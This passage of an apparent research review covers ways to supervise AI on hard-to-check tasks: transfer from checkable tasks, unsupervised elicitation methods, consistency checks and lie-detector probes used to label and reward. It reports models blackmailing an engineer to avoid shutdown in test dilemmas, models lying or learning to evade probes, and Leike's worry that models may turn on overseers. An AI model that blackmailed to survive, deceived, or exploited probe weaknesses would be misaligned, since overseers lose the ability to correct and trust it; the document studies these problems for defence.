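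These results count against the hope that the gains from enough training on checkable tasks will transfer to all other tasks. Yet chat was a favourable case. People can compare two replies, so developers could build a reward model to improve chat where transfer fell short. They would have no such reward model for a safety argument that nobody can judge reliably, and they could not see where the benefit of training on checkable tasks had levelled off.

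### Training on answers that are hard to check

Developers might instead train directly on problems whose answers a rule-based program can't reliably check, with a capable model as the judge. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, using problems whose answers are expressions such as equations or piecewise functions. The same answer can be written in many forms, so a rule-based program often fails to recognise it. These answers are "hard to verify" only for such programs, and an expert could still judge them.

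Aggarwal and colleagues used a policy with 1.7 billion parameters and a judge with 32 billion. They first trained the judge to assess the policy's own answers, using labels from an even larger model. They then trained the policy on 3,000 problems and measured its average score in five mathematics competitions. In the runs below, the judge had no answer key.

| Training problems | Reward | Average score |
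|---|---|---|
| None | None | 35.20% |
| Easy to verify | Rule-based check | 39.63% |
| Easy to verify | Judge | 41.18% |
| Hard to verify | Rule-based check | 35.67% |
| Hard to verify | Judge | 43.41% |

Training with the judge on hard-to-verify problems beat training with the rule-based check on easy-to-verify ones by 3.78 points. Replacing the check with the judge on easy-to-verify problems added 1.55 points, and then switching to hard-to-verify problems added the other 2.23. More than half of that second gain came from a single competition, and in another the easy-to-verify problems gave better results. The evidence for using a capable judge is therefore stronger than the evidence for using hard-to-verify problems.

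The judge was also much stronger than the policy. When the 1.7-billion-parameter policy judged its own answers, it reached 38.84%, and training the small judge further didn't help. Developers supervising the most capable model available would have no stronger judge.

Even a strong judge transferred imperfectly from one model's answers to another's. The policy scored 40.41% or 41.08% when the 32-billion-parameter judge had been trained on a different model's answers, compared with 41.88% when the same judge had not yet had such training. This complicates a plan that trains an evaluator on easy tasks and then keeps it fixed, because the policy's answers change as it learns.

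Another experiment in the paper tested whether questions with easily checked answers make good training material. Aggarwal and colleagues generated questions on the same subjects in different formats and trained a separate model on each format. The model trained on multiple-choice questions scored 29.29% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The model trained to write out mathematical expressions scored 43.56%, though it had never trained on multiple choice. The researchers suspect that the listed options let a model work backwards from the answers, and that training rewarded this shortcut. Training on a task can therefore produce a skill that transfers poorly, even when the reward is perfectly accurate.

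### Does good conduct transfer?

Developers also want a model to behave well in situations that its training never covered. In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas and found that they sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem in Claude 4 largely to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, whereas in the dilemmas the model acted as an agent with tools.

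Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across three such tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses in which the AI was more likely to reason openly about its values. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%.

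Training on much less similar material worked just as well. In this dataset, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the AI gives a thoughtful answer but takes no action itself. Training on it reduced misbehaviour to about 1% with roughly one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of dilemmas. Claude had revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this revision, the rate was 19%, so the result depended on the quality of the answers as well as the subject of the conversations.

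The advice dataset also gave the best overall result on a separate automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on the dilemmas themselves improved scores on similar dilemmas but did not improve behaviour elsewhere as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the original test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A developer who trains on a test in this way can no longer rely on it to reveal the underlying fault, and may not have fixed that fault.

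Kutasov and colleagues think that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AI characters behave, much of it from science fiction. In line with this, Claude misbehaved more often when the test scenario gave the AI a different name. They therefore trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving admirably, none written to resemble the tests. With enough of this data, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

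Earlier training on documents can also change what a model learns from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on the specification. Good examples are therefore compatible with more than one set of values, and a developer cannot tell from the examples alone which set the model will learn.

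Despite these successes, transfer is still not dependable. Kutasov and colleagues showed that good conduct can carry over to unfamiliar situations with the better methods they tried, but they identified those methods by measuring the results.

### The training-proxy argument

Bowkis and colleagues object to relying on generalisation mainly because developers could not measure its results on tasks that nobody can grade. They call the task that developers care about the "true task" and the easier task used in training the "training proxy". In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and developers can score these predictions as soon as the results come in.

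The case for such a proxy rests on three claims:

- **The tasks are coupled.** Doing well on the proxy has to be a reliable sign of doing well on the true task. Suppose the existing tests all miss models that lie only when nobody can check. A model could predict every result correctly and still have no idea how to design an experiment that catches such a lie.
- **They stay coupled in deployment.** The tests might reveal dishonesty in today's models but not in later ones that recognise a test. Skill at predicting the results would then stop being a sign of skill at detecting dishonesty.
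- **Performance itself carries over.** A model might predict results well for the kinds of system it trained on and badly for a new kind, even if the two tasks remained coupled.

Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the last two claims, because developers have promising ways to deal with changing conditions, such as continuing to train a model on data from its deployment. The first claim is the main obstacle. To measure coupling, a developer has to compare performance on the proxy with performance on the true task, but developers turned to a proxy because they could not grade the true task.

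Transfer could still succeed. A model that learned to predict the results of honesty tests might well become good at designing them, but developers would have no direct way to find out, and a plausible proxy may be a bad one. Before the experiments on Claude, examples of an AI behaving well in a dilemma would have looked like a closer proxy for good conduct than conversations in which it only gives advice. The advice turned out to be the better training material, but Kutasov and colleagues could establish this only because they could count how often the model misbehaved.

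Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. One is to learn enough about how models generalise to predict which proxies will work without grading the true task. Existing experiments show some patterns, such as weaker transfer across larger gaps in difficulty, but they are far from providing a theory that could justify trusting a model with a safety decision. The other way is to get better at grading the true task, for instance through debate or another form of scalable oversight.

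Bowkis and colleagues argue that a proxy could save effort even when oversight can grade the true task. A debate that takes too much effort to run on every training example might be practical for a few hundred, enough to check whether a model trained on the proxy has learned the true task. The check can be no better than the debate, however, and they doubt that existing forms of oversight can handle the hardest research judgements.

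### Combining transfer with oversight

Leike had already proposed combining the two approaches in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, an essay he wrote soon after OpenAI's paper on weak-to-strong generalisation. He starts from human judgements that are less accurate than the strong model could be, but most of his suggestions would also work with reliable judgements of easier tasks. He lists eight combinations, which the table sorts by how the two methods fit together.

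| Arrangement | How it works |
|---|---|
| Oversight supplies the labels | People label answers with an AI assistant's help, or judge debates, and a strong model learns to extend their judgements to new cases. |
| Generalisation covers the smallest parts | Models split a task until it divides no further, and a reward model that generalises from human preferences judges the pieces. |
| One method follows the other | A policy trained through generalisation takes part in oversight, or a policy trained with oversight goes through weak-to-strong training. |
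| Each method has its own tasks | Developers use oversight where it works and generalisation where it doesn't, or where labels are very scarce. |
| One method checks the other | Developers train with oversight and evaluate the result with a reward model that generalises from human labels, or train with that reward model and have people look for faults with an AI assistant's help. |

Combining weak-to-strong training with scalable oversight could extend supervision further than either method alone. Leike set a target of supervising models with up to 10,000 times the effective pretraining compute of a human-level model. He roughly guessed that simple weak-to-strong training might account for a factor of 10, and the advantage of evaluating work over producing it for another 10 to 100. Scalable oversight or other techniques would have to supply the remaining factor of 10 to 100. He stressed that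 these numbers were illustrative, since compute is an imperfect measure of ability.

Many of the combinations depend on a strong reward model that generalises from limited human judgements. Leike noted that his team had not yet studied how well such a model withstands optimisation. The drop from 16.0% to 10.7% in Sun and colleagues' mathematics experiment is one reason for caution. It came from a small and now outdated model, but a developer without answers to the hard problems would miss this kind of failure.

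He worried more about the model being trained. Developers who rely on generalisation for a task they cannot evaluate take what he called a "leap of faith", even if the method has worked everywhere they could test it. A superhuman model would probably understand when they were doing this, which he said makes it "a particularly natural point for models to turn on us". The training-proxy argument holds even if the model is not hostile, because a proxy can fail through ordinary error.

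Leike wrote that he was "not a fan" of taking this leap. He thought generalisation would still be useful without it, either to get more out of a small number of carefully supervised examples or to check a model trained by other means. Such a check is most informative when its errors differ from those of the training signal. If the judges of the experiment reports missed the same statistical flaw with and without an assistant, a policy trained on the assisted labels and a reward model trained on the unassisted labels could both treat a false report as sound.

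## Using a model's own consistency as the signal

Training on easy tasks still requires people to label those tasks correctly. Unsupervised elicitation tries to get a model's best judgement without any labels. OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments suggested that labels may only need to point a large model to a distinction it already represents. If so, and if truth has some recognisable property, a developer could look for that property instead of collecting labels. Researchers have mostly tried consistency. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, and true answers to related questions tend to support one another.

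### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which fits a probe to a model's activations and leaves the model itself unchanged. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", it creates two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The model reads both, and the probe converts the activations for each text into a probability that it is true. Call these p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

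loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 50% would make this term zero, so the second term measures confidence. It is small only if at least one of the probabilities is close to 0.

| | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good pair | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
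| Bad pair | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Undecided pair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the bad pair, the probe rates both a statement and its negation as probably true. Swapping the numbers in the good pair reverses the answer but leaves the loss at 0.01, so the loss can be used to sort questions into two groups but not to tell which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues tried both options and reported the more accurate one, but identifying it requires correct labels. They suggest that a developer could in principle use conjunctions to work out which group is "yes" without labels.

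The most obvious difference between the two texts is their last word. To stop the probe from detecting only that word, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. However, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most, reached 70.1% without the consistency rule. Most of CCS's accuracy therefore seems to come from using paired activations rather than from the rule.

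### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further and used a model's own labels to train it. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of true-or-false labels that the pretrained model can easily predict from one another. It gives each set the score

α × Σ log P(label | its question, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

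where α sets the balance between the two parts. Wen and colleagues call the first part mutual predictability. Suppose there are four solutions to mathematics problems, two right and two wrong. If the labels follow correctness, the model might give each one a probability of 90% after seeing the other three, and the logarithms add up to −0.42. If the labels follow no pattern, each might get 50%, for a total of −2.77.

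Labelling every solution "true" would also be very predictable. The second part of the score counts against this, because two different answers to the same problem cannot both be right. The penalty alone left many contradictions in place, so the search also repairs them directly:

1. It starts with a few examples, typically eight, and gives them random labels.
2. It picks another example and assigns the label that the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
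3. It resolves any contradictions by choosing the consistent combination with the best score.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it may still keep the change, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on.

The search can return to an example and relabel it, so poor initial labels harmed the results only moderately. The table compares the alternatives with training or prompting that uses ICM's labels, mostly on Meta's Llama 3 models.

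| Task | Labels from people or an answer key | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better chat reply (Alpaca) | 65.5% (one person's judgement per pair) | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which blogger is a man | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% | Not reported |

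The blog task is the closest to supervising a model that is better than people, because human annotators were right only 60% of the time. The TruthfulQA result is weaker evidence than it looks. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) points out that the consistency rule for that dataset used the answer key. Answers with the same true label had to receive the same predicted label, so one obviously false answer could reveal which others were false.

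Wen and colleagues also used ICM with Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of replies without human help. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a chat assistant. When scored by a separate reward model from Anthropic, the assistant was about as good on average as one trained with human labels. The assistant did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. The reward model trained on ICM's labels was less accurate on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels. Human labels made the biggest difference on two difficult test sets, where most of the other reward models scored close to chance.

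### Bootstrapping from the model's own answers

Shrivastava and colleagues investigated which parts of ICM were responsible for its success and found that a much simpler procedure, bootstrapped few-shot labelling, did nearly as well. The model first answers a batch of questions with no examples. Eight of these answers, half "true" and half "false", go into the prompt as examples for a second batch. Answers from the second batch then serve as examples for a third, and so on. In the most successful version, the researchers also removed contradictions after each round.

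This version recovered 83–100% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. Fine-tuning the models with it recovered 91–99% of the corresponding gap. But putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt recovered 53–93%, so much of the apparent success of unsupervised methods on these datasets may come from showing the model what kind of question to answer.

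Bootstrapping also takes far less compute. Each ICM step runs the model on every example labelled so far, so doubling the dataset roughly quadruples the compute needed. With a 70-billion-parameter model, ICM took hours to label 256 examples on four high-end chips, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM's results with its published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy reached about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the batch was complete.

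The unsupervised methods also stopped matching correct labels when there was more data. When the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, accuracy with correct labels rose by roughly ten percentage points. The unsupervised methods mostly stayed at the same accuracy, and some fell to near chance. Larger training runs with correct labels probably teach a model new things, which its own labels cannot do.

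### Consistent answers to the wrong question

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of where the missing supervision comes from. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log probability that a model gives to the whole set, with each answer conditioned on those before it. They show that debate maximises coherence and that bootstrapping and ICM come close. The most coherent answers are also those that the pretrained model can describe most briefly. The theory's guarantee of accuracy is strongest when the pretrained model closely matches the process that generates the correct answers. If the model's training text favours a mistaken belief, maximising coherence may well reinforce it.

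For CCS, the problem comes from the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe for any yes-or-no feature of a question can achieve zero loss. Let h be 1 if a question has an even number of words and 0 otherwise, and suppose that a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term is (h − h)² = 0. The confidence term is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The loss therefore cannot distinguish this probe from one that detects truth. Which probe training finds depends on which features the model represents and how prominently.

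In experiments at Google DeepMind, Farquhar and colleagues tested whether CCS probes could tell if a film review was positive when the prompt also contained a distracting feature. When they put "Banana" or "Shed" at the end of each prompt at random, many probes learned to detect the word perfectly, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. A third experiment involved sorting texts by topic. Alice gave no opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples showed that she answered wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. Although the CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, almost half of them gave her answer about companies and the correct answer about everything else.

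Beliefs that many people share are a more serious version of the same problem. A model that had read only the physics of 1880 would represent the belief in the aether. Labels based on this belief would predict one another well and would never mark a statement and its negation as both true, so they would score well under both CCS and ICM. Today's models also need to represent what a typical person would say, because that helps them predict human writing.

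One reply, which Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns, is that a model probably contains only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text.

These methods also cannot find a concept that is not salient to the model. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing on it.

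### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Consistency can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. In one common version, a model attempts the same problem many times, and every attempt that gives the most common answer earns a reward. Suppose 7 of 16 attempts answer 12, 5 give the correct answer of 15, and the rest are scattered. Training rewards the seven wrong attempts and makes 12 more common next time. The signal is least reliable on the hardest problems, because the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty (*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

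*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards based on agreement with rewards based on the model's confidence. Both kinds strengthen preferences the model already has. Accuracy rose and then fell with every method tested, and when it fell depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness. Training on small datasets avoided this fall.

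*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains one way the collapse happens. A change that makes the same answer more likely on every problem gains reward from all of them, so it gains more than a change that helps with only one problem. In the extreme, the model gives the same answer to everything, and its reward keeps rising as it gets worse. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that whether majority votes can replace a verified reward depends on whether their errors push the model in the same direction.

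### The March 2026 stress tests

Most of the encouraging results came from tidy datasets, with equal numbers of true and false examples and a definite answer to every question. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when data are less tidy. They summarised the work on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in March 2026 as *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

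| Challenge | Data | What a good method would do |
|---|---|---|
| Features more salient than truth | GSM8K solutions with a professor's opinion, extra punctuation or a changed tense; political statements (LIAR); comments on news sites (Civil Comments) | Judge the property that the prompt asks about |
| Imbalanced training data | GSM8K with 0–100% correct solutions; sequences of computer commands (Ctrl-Z), of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe | Rank correct solutions above wrong ones and safe commands above malicious ones |
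| Questions without a knowable answer | GSM8K mixed with political value judgements | Be confident only about the mathematics |

The researchers used the pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, without further training. They tested bootstrapped few-shot prompting, CCS, PCA and an easy-to-hard probe, which they trained on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. For comparison, they also tested direct questions, random probes, prompts with random labels, and prompts and probes that used the correct labels.

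They also tried two ideas for doing better, which they call hopes. The first is to combine many unsupervised probes, since one of them may have found truth even if the most prominent feature is something else. In one version, they reversed each new probe if it disagreed with the existing ensemble on at least half of the examples. The second is to add easy labelled data. One method trained a single probe on both the CCS loss and the easy labels, and another gave more weight to the ensemble probes that did well on the easy data.

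Salient features misled most methods. When the prompt gave a professor's answer, which was right half the time, accuracy on GSM8K usually fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On LIAR, the prompt asked whether a political statement was factually correct, but the labels from every method except ensembles of PCA probes matched the statement's political leaning more closely than its truth. On Civil Comments, the prompt asked about sexually explicit content, but the labels from every method except bootstrapped prompting, including those ensembles, matched toxicity at least as closely.

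Imbalanced data should be a problem for CCS, which removes the effect of the last word by subtracting one average from the "Yes" texts and another from the "No" texts. If every solution in the training set is correct, all the "Yes" texts are true and all the "No" texts are false, so the subtraction also removes the difference between true and false. CCS and PCA did get much worse when all the GSM8K solutions were correct. The same reasoning applies when all the solutions are wrong, but in that case both methods did as well as usual or better.

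The command data are closer to a real safety task, because a developer looking for malicious behaviour will have mostly harmless examples. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75 (guessing scores 0.5). It reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. The imbalance could not affect this probe because its training data contained no commands.

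For the third challenge, the researchers measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the mathematics questions:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²].

G stands for the scores on GSM8K, P for those on political claims, and μ for the average of each. A method gets close to 100% if it gives mathematics solutions very high or very low scores and political claims scores near the middle. A method that treats both kinds of question alike gets 50%. Every method without access to the correct labels scored below 60%, though some ranked the mathematics solutions well. Bootstrapped prompting marked all politically liberal answers as correct, and CCS mostly learned to tell mathematics from politics.

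No method was reliable on all three challenges. The ensembles and mixed methods sometimes did better than the others, but a developer without an answer key could not tell when. The test setup also favoured the methods in some respects, because the researchers used correct labels to decide which side of an unsupervised probe meant "true" and read activations from the layer where CCS had worked best on ordinary GSM8K.

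The results do not rule out better methods. Canavan and colleagues tested neither fine-tuning nor weak-to-strong training, so they did not test the full procedure behind ICM's best results. The models had to answer without a chain of thought, and Llama 3.1 is far behind current models. Mixing school mathematics with political opinions is also artificial, and made it easy for a probe to separate the two sources. But none of the tests included a model that might deliberately interfere with the method, which would make the problem harder.

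### Can enough checks expose a liar?

Leike proposed using consistency more broadly in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. He treats many alignment techniques as checks on whether a model's claims fit together:

- The answer to a whole task should match the result of doing its parts separately and combining them.
- The model's behaviour should fit its own explanations and critiques.
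- Its answers should agree when a supervisor asks the same question in different ways, especially if it cannot share information between them.
- Its claims should match those of copies that received weak-to-strong training on human labels.
- Its claims should fit what researchers understand about its inner workings.
- Its statements should obey the rules of logic and probability.
- Its behaviour should fit its own reading of a constitution or a general instruction.

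Leike argues that a model that passes enough of these checks either tells the truth or is "an incredibly consistent liar". Each new check makes lying harder, so developers need enough of them that even their best models cannot lie consistently.

There is a good argument that consistency checks can expose invented claims. A model that makes up a result also has to make up the data, the method and the answers to follow-up questions, and copies of the model that cannot communicate may make up different ones. If each of ten independent checks had a 30% chance of exposing an invented claim, the claim would survive all ten only 2.8% of the time.

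The stress tests point to a third possibility, a model that consistently reports something other than the truth. A method that labels political statements by their leaning applies one simple rule everywhere, so repeating a question will produce the same answer. The same is true of a model that always reports what a typical person believes. Neither has to keep track of a lie, so neither needs the exceptional ability that Leike's argument requires of a liar. Farquhar and colleagues expected more sophisticated consistency checks to have this weakness too, because a simulated person's beliefs will tend to satisfy them.

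But Canavan and colleagues tested only simple forms of consistency, and Leike's argument depends on combining many different checks. A mistaken belief would be less likely to pass some of the other checks. A model that believed in the aether could answer every rephrased question consistently and still have trouble explaining the Michelson–Morley result. Comparing a model with copies trained on human labels, or studying its inner workings, also brings in information from outside the model. Outside information was useful in the stress tests, where labels for simple number comparisons produced the best detector of malicious commands. But the probe trained on those labels still tracked political leaning on prompts requesting facts.

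## Using detectors of a model's internal states to label and reward

A probe trained without labels may detect whichever feature of the data is most prominent, such as a statement's political leaning. Developers who can get some correct labels can train a probe on those instead, then use it to label or score far more answers than anyone has time to check. They could also use the probe to supervise tasks that people cannot evaluate, if it stayed accurate on answers that its labellers could not have judged.

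### How a probe works

A language model computes a list of several thousand activations at each layer for every token it reads or writes. The simplest probe is a logistic regression on one such list. Given activations h, it estimates the probability that an answer is deceptive as

P(deceptive) = σ(w · h + b),

where w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b until these probabilities agree with a set of known labels. The language model produces the activations anyway, so scoring one more answer costs very little.

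The developer then picks a threshold and flags every answer that the probe scores above it. Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate (the share of deceptive answers flagged) and the false positive rate (the share of honest answers flagged).

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset called DolusChat to study such probes. Each of its 65,000 examples contains background facts, a user's question, an honest answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The honest answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. Cundy and Gleave fitted a probe to 5% of the examples, using activations taken at the end of each answer from the middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama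 model. Its AUROC was 0.993, so it almost always gave a deceptive answer a higher score than an honest one.

They also tested the probe on reworded answers. In one scenario, an assistant had invented a company's environmental record for a museum exhibit, and a visitor asked whether anyone had verified it. A false "yes" scored above 0.999, even in Russian or in rhyme. Changing a few words to make the answer true lowered the score to almost zero. But a false answer that used words such as "unfortunately", which are common in the dataset's honest answers, scored only 0.07. The probe was evidently responding partly to falsehood and partly to style.

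In principle, a probe can pick up information that the text doesn't contain. Suppose two models deny, in the same words, that they have a hidden goal, and one of them is lying. Even an expert couldn't tell which one from the text. If the lying model represents the goal it denies, its activations will differ from the honest model's, and a probe could detect the difference.

### Sending suspicious answers to a trusted labeller

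Cundy and Gleave studied a method called Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), which uses a probe only while labelling. It assumes that cheap labellers prefer a convincing lie to the truth, while expensive, trusted labellers recognise lies. The method has four steps:

1. Trusted labellers mark a small set of answers as honest or deceptive, and the developer fits the probe to these labels.
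2. The probe scores every answer in a much larger dataset and flags the suspicious ones.
3. Trusted labellers judge the flagged answers, and cheap labellers judge the rest.
4. The developer trains a reward model on the resulting preferences and then trains a policy, as in ordinary RLHF.

In the experiments, a fixed rule simulated both kinds of labeller. It gave 2 points to a lie that the probe missed, 1 point to an honest answer and −1 to a flagged lie. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a missed lie is preferred to an honest answer 73% of the time, and a flagged lie 12% of the time. If the probe flags a share t of all lies, a lie scores 2 − 3t points on average, so an honest answer scores higher once t exceeds one third. At a true positive rate of 80%, the average lie scores −0.4. This calculation assumes that the policy doesn't learn which lies the probe misses.

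Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI (2026) tested whether SOLiD still works for larger models in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They used Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. When the probe caught 99% of the lies in the labelling data, undetected deception fell from 34% of the trained policy's answers for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend. When the probe caught at least 80% of the lies, the Llama trend held even without the 405-billion-parameter model, which the team could afford to train only a few times.

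The 14% rate of undetected deception and the probe's 99% detection rate were measured on different answers. The 99% applies to lies already in the labelling data, whereas undetected deception is measured on new answers that the policy writes after training. The researchers also measured undetected deception with the probe's threshold fixed at 0.999, regardless of the threshold used for labelling. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the probe caught only about 80% of lies at that threshold. The 14% may therefore include lies that the probe would have flagged at the lower threshold used for labelling.

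Better detection only partly explains why larger models did better. They were also less deceptive before reinforcement learning began, and the training penalised the policy for moving far from its starting point. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' statistical analysis, the starting model's deceptiveness and the reward model's preference for undetected lies usually had effects of similar size on the final result. The trend is good news for developers whose models start out mostly honest, but it is weaker evidence about models that start out deceptive.

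### What false positives cost

SOLiD saves money only if the probe leaves most honest answers unflagged. Suppose a developer has 100,000 answers to label, of which 1% are deceptive, and the probe has a true positive rate of 90%. It flags 900 of the 1,000 deceptive answers. With a false positive rate of 0.3%, it also flags 297 of the 99,000 honest answers. Trusted labellers then read 1,197 answers instead of 100,000, and about three quarters of them are deceptive.

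This leaves out the cost of finding lies to fit the probe to. If lies make up a share f of all answers, a developer who checks answers at random has to read about n/f of them to find n lies. For N answers, Cundy and Gleave give the total number of trusted labels as

n/f + N × [TPR × f + FPR × (1 − f)],

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The second part is the 1,197 answers from the example. If the probe needs 300 lies, the first part is 30,000. If it needs 3,000, roughly the number in Cundy and Gleave's main experiment, the first part is 300,000, and it would be cheaper to have trusted labellers judge all 100,000 answers.

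A less accurate probe that needs fewer lies to train on can therefore be the better choice. In one of Cundy and Gleave's calculations, 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, and a probe fitted to 300 examples catches 80% of them with a false positive rate of 5%. SOLiD needs 18,000 trusted labels and gives the average lie −0.4 points. If the developer used the same 18,000 labels for random checks, the average lie would earn about 1.5 points, more than an honest answer.

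Developers can also avoid the search by fitting the probe to lies from another source, such as existing datasets or models instructed to deceive. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with two other datasets: MASK, which puts a model under pressure to contradict what it believes, and TrueFalseFacts, a set of 612 simple statements, half of them false. The policies they trained with these probes were about as honest as before, but the probes flagged many more honest answers. The table takes the false positive rates that Hollinsworth and colleagues measured on DolusChat at a true positive rate of 90% and applies them to the example of 100,000 answers.

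| Model family | Data for fitting the probe | False positive rate | Honest answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | DolusChat | 0.3% | 297 | 75% |
| Llama | MASK | 3.7% | 3,663 | 20% |
| Llama | TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 13,860 | 6% |
| Qwen | DolusChat | 1.9% | 1,881 | 32% |
| Qwen | MASK | 43–67% | 42,570–66,330 | 1–2% |

At a false positive rate of 43%, trusted labellers have to read 43,470 answers to find the same 900 lies. Results were much better for Llama models than for Qwen models, and a developer could not know in advance which to expect. However, the false positive rate is fairly easy to measure. Most answers are honest, so a modest number of trusted labels would reveal a high rate. The true positive rate on new data is harder to measure because that again requires finding lies.

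A probe's accuracy depends on which model wrote the answers it was fitted to, as well as on their subject. Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted a probe to answers from other companies' models, then used it to label the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's own answers. When set to catch a high proportion of the dishonest answers, the probe also flagged more than half of the honest ones. They recommend fitting the probe to the model's own answers if those are what it will label.

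A variant, SOLiD-Defer, needs no trusted labellers after the first step. It rejects every flagged answer, honest or not, by giving it −1 point, so each false positive distorts the training data. When the probe wrongly flags an honest answer, the label becomes more likely to favour the lie that answer is paired with. The chance rises from 73% to 95% if the probe missed the lie, and from 12% to 50% if it flagged the lie too.

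The results for this variant are mixed. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary experiments, deception rose again at true positive rates between 90% and 100%, where false positives became common. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the variant matched the full method, with undetected deception of roughly 10–20% at true positive rates of at least 90%. It still worked when the false positive rate of a probe fitted to MASK reached about 50%. But they didn't test whether punishing so many honest answers made the models worse at other things, and they recommend the variant only when false positives are rare.

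All these experiments use simplified labels. Every comparison pairs an honest answer with a lie, whereas in ordinary preference data both answers may be honest and differ in quality. The lies in DolusChat also contradict facts in the conversation, so a language model monitor that reads the text can easily spot them. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect such a monitor to outperform a probe on this dataset. SOLiD's results therefore show that a probe can be used to choose which answers get expensive labels, but not that it finds lies a careful reader would miss.

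### Using probe scores as a reward

A probe can also supply the reward itself. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, used this approach in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026). They trained Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to produce fewer hallucinations, which are factual claims that a model makes up. Checking a long answer for hallucinations is slow because each claim may need a web search.

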